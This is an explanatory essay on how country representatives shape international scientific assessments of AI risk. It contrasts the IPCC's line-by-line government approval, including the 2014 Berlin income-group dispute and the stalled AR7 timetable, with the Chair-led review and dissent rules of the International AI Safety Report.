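# How country representatives contribute to international scientific assessments of AI risk

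## What a scientific assessment is and where governments enter it

A scientific assessment is a report that gathers and weighs existing research for policymakers without doing new experiments. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2023, governments have set up similar efforts for artificial intelligence. They include the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the UN Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the General Assembly created in August 2025; and a scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act. The role of national governments varies a good deal among these efforts.

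Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form that decision makers can use. They call an effort formal when an outsider can identify the product, the participants and the issuing authority. An assessment is published, unlike the advice a minister receives in private. Much of the politics comes from the selection, because governments care who decides which knowledge goes in.

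### Why governments want a shared assessment of AI

Policymakers often have to make decisions about AI risk before they have conclusive evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025, for example, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

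AI developers also hold much of the evidence. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work to check it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. According to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), this concentration of expertise in companies can leave policymakers short of the technical knowledge they need.

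A scientific assessment can give many governments the same reading of the public evidence, but it does not give them access to companies' private files. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that the interim AI report of May 2024 relied on published sources and could not take in proprietary or classified data. When they wrote, only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up AI safety institutes, the state bodies that study advanced AI. Most other governments would have had to rely on a foreign government or a company, and governments are wary of both. Clark and colleagues describe a view common among scholars of international relations, that national policymakers discount information from other states because they suspect an attempt to manipulate them. Taking part in a joint assessment is one way for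 governments to avoid that suspicion.

The AI report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the first of its kind according to the UK government (2023). Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, took part along with the EU. They agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety on the first day and to support a report on the science on the second. The UK government set out the terms in *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio would chair the work, advised by an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives. The UK would supply the secretariat, the staff who organise an assessment. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

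### Six stages at which a government can act

Governments can enter an assessment at any of these points:

1. Commissioning the report: the UK asked Bengio to chair the AI report.
2. Setting its scope: member states of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, help to settle the objectives and outline of an assessment.
3. Choosing the people: as the United Nations, in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, reported, the Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in a vote that the United States asked to have on the record.
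4. Reviewing drafts: governments comment on drafts from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation.
5. Approving the text: governments in the climate panel go through the summary for policymakers line by line.
6. Using the result: in a UK government press release, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan said the interim AI report would inform talks at the Seoul summit of May 2024.

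Influence at the early stages is the hardest to see in the finished text. The 2025 edition of the AI report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, after what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, he and his colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A reviewer who cares about copyright can do little once the scope excludes it, so it matters who sets the scope. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair does so after taking the panel's advice.

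It is harder to ensure in advance that governments will use a report, because even a government that helped write it can ignore it. The United Nations has at least set a time to consider its panel's work, which will feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation.

### Officials, nominees and experts in a personal capacity

People use the word "representative" for three kinds of participant in these bodies. An official who speaks for a government states that government's position. A nominee is someone a government puts forward, and may be an official or an outside expert. An expert who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions from a government or an employer.

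The categories overlap because nomination concerns how someone got the seat, while the other two concern whose view the person gives. For example, under the European Commission's (2016) decision on its expert groups, members in a personal capacity "shall act independently and in the public interest", while national authorities nominate their own representatives and are responsible for their expertise. Selection by a politician does not determine whose view a member gives. The President of the European Commission appoints the members of the EU's ethics advisory group, but they serve in a personal capacity and advise "independently from any outside influence".

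The papers behind the AI report use looser terms for country representatives. The promise in the 2023 statement was for "representatives from countries", the 2024 rules use "nominated representatives", and Bengio and colleagues use both "nominees" and "representatives" for the same people.

Chief scientific advisers are hard to classify as either scientists or government representatives, because they are scientists by training and almost civil servants by position. In July 2025 the panel had three people with such a title, according to the membership page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*: Chris Johnson of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Mona Nemer of Canada, and Gill Jolly of New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. Their governments nominated them, but it is less clear whether they speak for their governments. Their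 job is to tell ministers what the evidence supports, even when ministers would rather hear something else. In a single email, an adviser could comment as a scientist, by writing that a paragraph misreads a study, and as an official, by writing that the paragraph will cause trouble for government policy.

"Personal capacity" is the least accurate term for these three people. It requires freedom from the employer's instructions, and the 2024 rules contain no clause that grants this to an adviser employed by a ministry, though such an adviser may well hold independent opinions. Johnson's position is even more constrained, because his department also houses the institute that runs the report's secretariat. The safest description of all three is "nominee", with the employer named alongside.

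### Review and approval

Review means commenting on a draft that its authors remain free to change or leave as it is. Approval means formal consent by governments, without which nobody can publish the text as agreed. The difference matters when a government objects to a sentence that the authors think is right. In a review, the authors can keep the sentence, though they may have to record the objection. In an approval session, they have to find wording the government will accept or drop the sentence. An adviser who mixes scientific and official comments can therefore do little harm in a review, but more in an approval session.

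IPBES, the biodiversity platform, uses both procedures on the same document. Under its guide for assessment teams, governments may send written comments between eight and two weeks before the plenary, the meeting of member states. The experts use these comments to prepare but do not produce a new draft. The governments then approve the summary line by line at the plenary.

The long underlying chapters need only "acceptance", a weaker form of consent that involves no line-by-line discussion. The climate panel has the same arrangement, and the IPCC (2024) explains that by accepting the chapters, governments agree that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject". Governments therefore mainly control the short text that ministers are likely to read.

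The UK government said the AI report's principles were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the climate panel, but it did not adopt that panel's requirement for government approval. The Chair makes the final decision on content, and panel members who still disagree can have their view noted. On its page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". "Control" would have been more accurate than "influence" in its ordinary sense, because on the same page the government credits industry leaders with valuable input and says the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed.

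### Why government involvement cuts both ways

Government involvement can make a report matter to governments, but it can also make the science in it less trusted. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that too much involvement compromises scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments produces findings that policymakers have no use for.

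The main argument for involving governments is that it helps an assessment gain acceptance and use after publication. Officials who have argued over a text know what is in it and find it awkward to disown later. Pouget and colleagues consider policymakers' involvement in drafting a powerful way to build acceptance. They also value the negotiation itself, because participants will meet again in other forums. Evidence that governments and others use the approved text comes from the climate panel. *The Politics of Approval*, an academic account of the panel's final sessions, reports that ministers, journalists and UN officials take up sentences and figures from the approved summary, and that these go on to shape climate negotiations.

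Government involvement also makes assessments slower and less candid. Pouget and colleagues say the climate panel's process takes five to seven years, which is very long for a technology that changes by the month. They think the risk of diluted findings is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for instance when experts assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They also note that critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Much of what governments want to know about AI is similarly uncertain, so dilution is probably a bigger problem for AI assessments than for climate ones.

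Government approval also does not convince everyone. After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It called the climate panel's reports "supposedly authoritative", even though 195 governments had consented to them.

The standard terms for judging an assessment come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Relevance, which the paper calls salience, is whether information bears on a choice that someone faces. Credibility is whether it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is whether the process was fair and took account of the values and concerns of those involved. A report that falls seriously short on any one of these can fail even if it does well on the other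 two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored its findings. The early climate panel had trouble with legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected to how few scientists from the developing world took part.

Efforts to raise one quality often lower another. Involving decision makers helps experts ask useful questions, but it can make the science look biased. Keeping them out protects credibility but reduces relevance, and sometimes legitimacy. Cash and colleagues also found cases where the trade-off was mild. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, water managers and government scientists worked together on a model of an overused aquifer. The farmers and managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do to the water level. The scientists kept their peer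 review, and local intermediaries kept the roles separate. Involving the farmers and managers seems to have done no damage because they had a say over the scope but not the results.

Cash and colleagues drew their cases from a Nebraska aquifer, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries, none of which has security stakes comparable to those of the rivalry between states over AI. Clark and colleagues applied the framework to global environmental assessments, but they set out to explore propositions and left hypothesis testing to others. A later study, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, applies the same criteria to health, with "quality" in place of credibility. The vocabulary has proved useful in several fields, but that does not show that it predicts which reports governments will heed.

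One result from Clark and colleagues does carry over easily. They expected the content of reports to explain most of the difference in influence, but came to think that the process mattered more, meaning who took part and how they dealt with one another before and after publication. They also concluded that each audience judges relevance, credibility and legitimacy for itself. The same panel of government nominees may reassure a ministry in Nairobi and put off a researcher in California.

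## The climate panel, where governments approve the summary line by line

The IPCC, whose members are countries, gives governments more control over wording than any of the AI bodies does. Each of its assessments has three main volumes, one from each working group. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how to adapt, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. The third volume of the fifth assessment, which governments considered in Berlin in April 2014, is a useful example because so much about it became public. According to Knopf (2014) on the blog RealClimate, 235 authors from 58 countries wrote its 16 chapters, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, and 900 outside experts reviewed them. The Summary for Policymakers had 33 pages.

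### From the outline to the government review

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), the plenary of member governments then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but governments still argue over it. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed mentions of "fossil fuel" at this stage, because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

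Each government designates a focal point, its official contact for the panel's business, and nominates experts as possible authors. Observer organisations can also nominate experts. The working group's Bureau, a committee of elected members, selects authors from these lists but can also pick people it knows from their publications. A government therefore has no right to a place for its nominees and no formal veto over anyone else. The Bureau has to aim for a range of views and regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries in each group of authors.

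Outside experts review the authors' first draft, which government focal points receive only for information. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Each government must send one integrated set of comments through its focal point, so a foreign ministry and a weather service that disagree have to resolve their differences first. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check what reviewers asked for and what changed as a result.

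The IPCC's schedule for one current special report, an assessment of a single issue, runs from a first authors' meeting in March 2025 to approval in March 2027. Most of those two years is spent on drafting and revision. Three review periods of eight weeks each take up less than a quarter of the time, and the approval session takes five days.

### How a plenary settles a sentence

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary. Governments comment on it in writing, the authors revise it, and it then goes to a plenary session that usually lasts a week. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 60% of the drafting authors in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and 34% from the United States, Germany and the UK alone. For many developing countries, the plenary is the main chance to change how the summary frames the problem. In April 2014, 107 countries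 sent representatives to the six-day plenary in Berlin, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

The authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the text. When delegates object to a sentence, the authors explain the finding behind it and suggest other wording. If that fails, the chair of the session can send the dissatisfied delegates into a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor. When many countries object, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Any wording agreed in a huddle or contact group goes back to the plenary, which accepts the sentence when nobody asks to speak.

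If governments cannot agree on a passage, the rules allow a footnote that records the different views. Delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary and generally ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to delete the passage, which is often easier than agreeing on what it should say. The authors have some power too, because the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. De Pryck recounts that when governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth assessment's synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

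Governments accept the underlying chapters without approving them line by line, so the cover of the full report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. They may have to adjust a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list any such changes.

### The income groups in Berlin

The draft summary that went to Berlin sorted countries into four income groups and showed each group's emissions. Emissions in upper-middle-income countries had climbed steeply over the previous decade. The UN climate negotiations had long divided countries into developed countries and everyone else, and in 2014 governments were working towards what became the Paris Agreement. Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* quotes press reports in which developing countries objected that the graphs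 would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action.

As the objectors wanted, the approved summary left out three figures and ten figure panels that grouped emissions by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. A paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked also caused conflict. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, compared the approved text with a leaked draft and noted that the lost information remained in the 16-chapter report. The same governments accepted that report at the same session, so they seem to have objected more to the prominence of the income groups than to the accuracy of the data.

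The authors disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, thought he and his colleagues had tried to be open about their assumptions. This "enlightened approach came under attack in Berlin", he said in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. He did not think better procedures would solve the problem, because facts and values are hard to separate in this kind of work. Other frustrated authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Some researchers, including David Victor, a working group author, have since proposed giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

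Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the report, agreed with the governments on the principle that scientists and governments should keep working on the summary together. They took this position in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* (2014). In a press release carried by Energy Daily, they argue that this collaboration gives the IPCC its credibility as a voice of scientists "but with more weight for policy". In their view, grouping countries by income and grouping them by treaty both carry political meaning, and authors do better to anticipate the reaction.

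An earlier dispute partly supports this. In September 2013 large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage in the Working Group I summary on cumulative emissions, the basis for the idea of a global carbon budget. The passage was among the last the session approved. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered policy, the authors had learned of the objections from review comments and rumours and prepared their text with them in mind. The passage survived and nearly doubled in length. Preparation cannot explain everything, since the income groups touched more directly on which countries should pay.

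### What changes between the draft and the approved summary

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough comparison of drafts and approved texts. For all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, it compares the draft that governments received for their last written comments with the final version. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest, as governments asked for explanations and qualifications. For example, a passage on the supposed pause in global warming went from 54 words to 128.

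The Berlin summary also grew, by 27%, even though it lost the figures on income groups, so length is a poor measure of dilution. The ratio of words deleted to words added is a better one. It was 0.33 for the Berlin summary and 0.47 for the Working Group II summary of 2007, another tense session, but between 0.07 and 0.17 for the other six.

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions to one summary, that of Working Group II in the fifth assessment, and gave each up to two purposes. The authors had made 598 of these revisions before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the plenary. The two stages had different emphases:

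| Purpose of the revision | Before the plenary | During the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

These numbers suggest that most government comments lead to ordinary editing, much of it before the plenary. However, the researchers had a stake in the process. One of the four, Chris Field, had co-chaired Working Group II, and the team relied on its familiarity with the summary to judge the purpose of each change. A label such as "balance" could cover either a fair correction or a concession to a government that disliked the finding. The study does not show whether the plenary made the science more or less accurate.

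In IPBES, the biodiversity panel, experts do not redraft the summary after the last written comments. In the climate summary that Mach and colleagues classified, two-thirds of the revisions came at that stage, so IPBES probably handles more routine corrections during the approval session. The advantage is that delegates negotiate the text they studied at home. In the IPCC, according to *The Politics of Approval*, the final draft often reaches governments only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

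### Shared ownership and diluted findings

The IPCC's leaders have stressed the argument that approval makes a report hard to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called approval "a little jewel" because, he said, it is the only place where scientists can test their explanations on the governments that will use them. Campaigners now also cite the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, a use that governments may not have intended.

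Governments do not always stand behind the reports they approve. After governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. A delegate's approval also does not mean that everyone at home knows the findings. The UK has taken part in the IPCC throughout, yet one study of its legislators is titled *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*.

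Critics say that requiring governments' consent weakens the text. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes press reports about the approval of a later synthesis summary in Switzerland. Delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat reportedly won changes that contradicted the scientific evidence. Some weakening may also happen before governments see a draft, because authors who know what a government will reject sometimes censor themselves, and comparing drafts with final texts cannot detect this.

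On balance, approval makes a summary harder to dismiss, but it does not bind a government that has changed its mind or never agreed. Most of the text loses little in the approval process. The losses are mainly on the few subjects that governments are negotiating elsewhere, which are often the ones on which a minister would most like a clear answer.

### The seventh assessment still has no timetable

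Governments also control the timetable. Since 2024 they have failed at six sessions in a row to agree when the three volumes of the seventh assessment should appear. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda noted at the Lima session in October 2025 that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable.

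Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes out in time for the next global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes at a climate summit in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that resist. They argue that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the burden on reviewers and lets more countries take part. Their case has some force, because the Bureaus selected the authors only in August 2025. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that the assessment would take about six and a half years in total, as the last two did.

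In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
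| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under every option, only the first volume would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, but options 1 and 4 would deliver the other two before the summit. Delegates could not choose an option, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. He called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

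By then the dispute had spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have used even the money it had. Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget, which Skea described as a "severe compromise". They postponed talks on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC said in its press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, found this "optimistic", even "misleading".

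A consensus rule protects small countries only if they can take part in the meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting difficult. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session reports that, according to a negotiator from Chad, fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

Skea said in April 2026 that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later dates have largely got them without persuading anyone, because the decision needs consensus and continued disagreement delays publication.

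### What carries over badly to AI

The most obvious problem is pace, since even the two-year schedule of an IPCC special report would be slow for AI. If governments had started one at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, they would have approved it in late 2025, after the interim AI report and its first full edition had come out. A full climate assessment is much larger. One recent cycle involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments. At a 2024 meeting in Istanbul, governments considered replacing the seventh assessment with a series of shorter special reports, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an account of the meeting, says they chose the usual format.

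The line-by-line approval session takes only about a week, so dropping it would not by itself make an assessment fast. But a yearly AI report would need a session every year, plus time for governments to study the draft, and small ministries would struggle to keep up. A single dispute could also delay an edition. A climate summary published six months late is still mostly correct, but an AI summary might by then describe models that developers have replaced.

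Approval would probably also achieve less for AI. Governments care about climate summaries partly because treaty negotiators use them, and delegates fight over figures for the same reason. AI has no comparable treaty, so governments would have less to gain from a text that binds them all. They could still disagree about a lot. A chart that ranked countries by the capability of their leading models, or by those models' safety test results, might be cut, as the income groups were in Berlin.

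The IPCC uses a lighter procedure for its technical papers. Experts and governments review the draft, governments comment once more, and the authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board. A footnote can record views that the paper does not adequately reflect, but governments do not approve or accept the result. The International AI Safety Report, whose Chair has the final say, works more like this than like line-by-line approval. The comparison is imperfect because a technical paper may use only material from existing IPCC reports, which governments have already accepted, while an AI report has to assess new evidence each time.

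## The rules of the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel

The International AI Safety Report has a far shorter rulebook than the climate panel. The principles and procedures that the UK government published on 1 February 2024 contain 33 numbered paragraphs, only three of which deal with disputes. None of the 33 provides for a vote by the Expert Advisory Panel.

### What the Chair decides and what the panel can do

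Each country at the Bletchley summit, the EU and the UN nominate one panel member each. Under the rules, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has no right to reject a nominee. He has the final say over the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the published version.

The panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The Chair presides at these meetings, and members give feedback on drafts. The rules set no quorum and no minimum time for reading a draft, whereas the climate panel gives reviewers at least eight weeks. The Chair could keep a sentence even if every nominee objected to it, but this would be unwise because the project depends on the goodwill of governments.

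Nominees can also influence the report before writing begins. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its later comments on the full draft. For the latest edition, outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they knew about. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so governments' nominees saw the consolidated draft at the same stage as the companies whose products it describes. But under the 2024 rules, nominees are the only reviewers who can see the near-final version or write a dissent note.

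A nominee can challenge a passage by appealing to the standards in the rules. Writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast, but they must cite only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They must also make clear where experts agree, and where and why experts disagree.

Paragraph 11 bans policy recommendations, which keeps out much of what governments would be most likely to fight over. For example, the 2026 edition states that most risk management by AI companies is voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements, but it does not recommend that other countries do the same. A finding can still embarrass a government that has decided against such a law, but that government's nominee has to respond with evidence.

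### How the rules handle a disagreement

The dispute procedure has four steps:

1. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content.
2. If the members still disagree after the panel has met, the Chair decides the substance of the matter.
3. The panel receives a near-final version of the report.
4. Any member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

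The first step requires the Chair to try for consensus, but he can publish without it. Only the fourth step lets a nominee add anything to the report against the Chair's wishes. The rules do not specify how long the nominee's note should be, who words it, whether it names the country, or whether the Chair may print a reply beside it. A one-line footnote would arguably be enough. Ireland's nominee used this option in the interim report.

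### A hypothetical objection about cyberattacks

In this invented example, which assumes that the 2024 rules apply, a draft contains the sentence "AI has made cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging." The writers cite security analyses by AI companies, which found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools. (The real 2026 edition relies on such analyses, but for the narrower point that attackers use the tools.) A nominee objects that the sentence overstates the evidence. She writes that the companies have shown that attackers use AI, but not that the attacks would have failed without it, and that outsiders cannot check the companies' records.

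The Secretariat puts her comment together with everyone else's and passes them to the writers. Her objection can then end in several ways:

| Decision by the Chair and writers | What readers see | What the nominee can still do |
|---|---|---|
| They accept the objection | "Attackers use AI tools, but the effect on the number and severity of attacks is unclear" | Nothing further is needed |
| They accept part of it | The original claim, with a sentence on the limits of company data or on disagreement among experts | Accept this, or ask for a dissent note |
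| They reject it and she asks for a note | The original claim, with her view in a footnote or appendix | Explain her view at home |
| They reject it and she does not ask for a note | The original claim alone | Criticise it in public, or advise her government to disregard it |

The case is harder if a second nominee, whose country has just suffered a serious attack, finds the same sentence too weak. The Chair and the Secretariat then have to look for wording that suits both, perhaps by separating what investigators have documented from what they suspect. If that fails, the Chair can side with either nominee or leave the draft unchanged, and both nominees can ask for a note.

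The first nominee can therefore insist on seeing the near-final text and on having her disagreement recorded, but she cannot force the writers to delete the sentence, add a source, answer her in writing or delay publication. No rule requires the Secretariat to publish her comment, whereas the climate panel publishes the comments it receives. If she persuades the writers to soften the sentence, an outsider who reads only the new version cannot tell whether she corrected a mistake or talked them out of a sound finding.

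### The writers, the senior advisers and the Secretariat

The Chair appoints the writers. In 2026 there were 33, including lead writers and chapter leads, and most worked at universities, research institutes or think tanks. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The 24 advisers in 2026 included the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Governments do not have to approve these appointments.

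The rules and the reports differ slightly on who controls the text. Under the rules, the Chair has the final say. According to all three editions, the writers, led by the Chair, together had "full discretion" over the content. The difference would matter only if Bengio, as Chair, disagreed with the writers about a finding.

The Secretariat has no formal say over findings, but it handles much of the process for incorporating nominees' comments into the report. It convenes the panel, collates the comments and coordinates the edits. It also advises the Chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. With more than 30 nominees and dozens of other reviewers, someone has to decide which comments make the same point and which need the Chair's attention. A nominee's objection that is classed as minor wording may never be properly considered, even if no one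 meant to ignore it.

Most of the Secretariat's staff work for the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and the rest work for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The interim report named one person at Mila. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* listed eight staff at the UK institute and two at Mila, and the 2026 edition listed nine and five. As Mila's share grows, the Secretariat becomes less British, but more of the work goes to the Chair's own institute and none goes to other governments.

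### One government as commissioner, host and owner

The UK government appointed Yoshua Bengio as Chair (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair the "State of the Science" Report*, 2023). The 2024 rules contain no procedure for the other countries to elect or replace the Chair.

Pouget and colleagues write that the UK set the panel's rules unilaterally, while the UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed on them. Both accounts may be partly right. The government announced the panel and published the rules on the same day, so the nominees as a group would have had little time to negotiate them, though they may well have consented.

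The UK also owns the copyright in all three editions. This has little practical effect because the Open Government Licence, under which the UK released them, lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text if they credit the source. The UK's control over staff and money matters more. If it withdrew its staff, the Chair would keep his authority over the wording but lose most of the people who run the review.

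Hosting may also have given British organisations an early advantage. In 2024 the Secretariat thanked five organisations for comments and support, all based in the UK, including the AI Safety Institute itself. The group has since widened, and about 30 civil society organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, reviewed the 2026 edition.

However, the UK promised not to interfere. Bengio wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that the government's agreement to the writers' "complete independence" had been important to him. The arrangements above mean that other governments have to rely on the UK's promise and on Bengio's willingness to hold the UK to it, though they do not show that the UK has changed a finding.

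Ministers can state their own views in the forewords. Each edition has one from a UK minister and one from a minister of the country hosting the next summit, although in 2025 the British and French ministers signed a joint text. In 2026 India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to call for fair access to computing power and data, a political point he could make there without needing the writers' approval.

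### The search for a permanent home

The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025) said the UK would provide the Secretariat only until the countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home" for the report. The UK expected talks at the UN and in the network of national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, also wanted the work to continue in the long term.

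Pouget and colleagues had already compared three possible hosts in August 2024. They asked whether each had the expertise and resources, whether it could avoid capture by any one group, whether it could withstand political disputes among its members or funders, and whether it included enough of the world:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
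| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network was new, and its members were mostly wealthy countries on friendly terms, without China. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, had long experience of producing annual technical reports, but it too would have found it hard to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but often raised its money project by project. Pouget and colleagues thought the UN would be a poor host for this report because it lacked staff with the UK institute's technical knowledge and because running a more political assessment alongside could compromise the report's independence.

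A move could also bring back the government control that the 2024 rules avoid. OECD members generally decide by consensus, so a single government might be able to hold up the report's budget or mandate even if it had no say over the wording. A new host would need to guarantee the Chair's authority in writing.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UK keep hosting the Secretariat until another body was ready, and so far it has. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, published in February 2026 by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, still placed the Secretariat in the UK institute. No permanent host appears to have been announced by early December 2026. One reason may be that every candidate has an obvious weakness, while the present arrangement works and the UK supplies most of the staff.

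The choice may be complicated because Bengio also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. His dual role should make it easier to avoid duplication, and Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel. But a government that distrusts his judgement now has him leading both assessments.

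### Whether anyone revised the rules

Paragraph 14 calls for reviewing and updating the rules before any further reports. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it, including the Chair's powers and the dissent procedure, to the two versions of the first report, published in May 2024 and January 2025. Read strictly, the rules on disputes did not cover the 2026 edition unless someone renewed them.

There is no public sign that anyone has revised the panel's rules. As of October 2025, the update log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page showed only one change since first publication, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The project has since moved to its own website, where a revision could have appeared.

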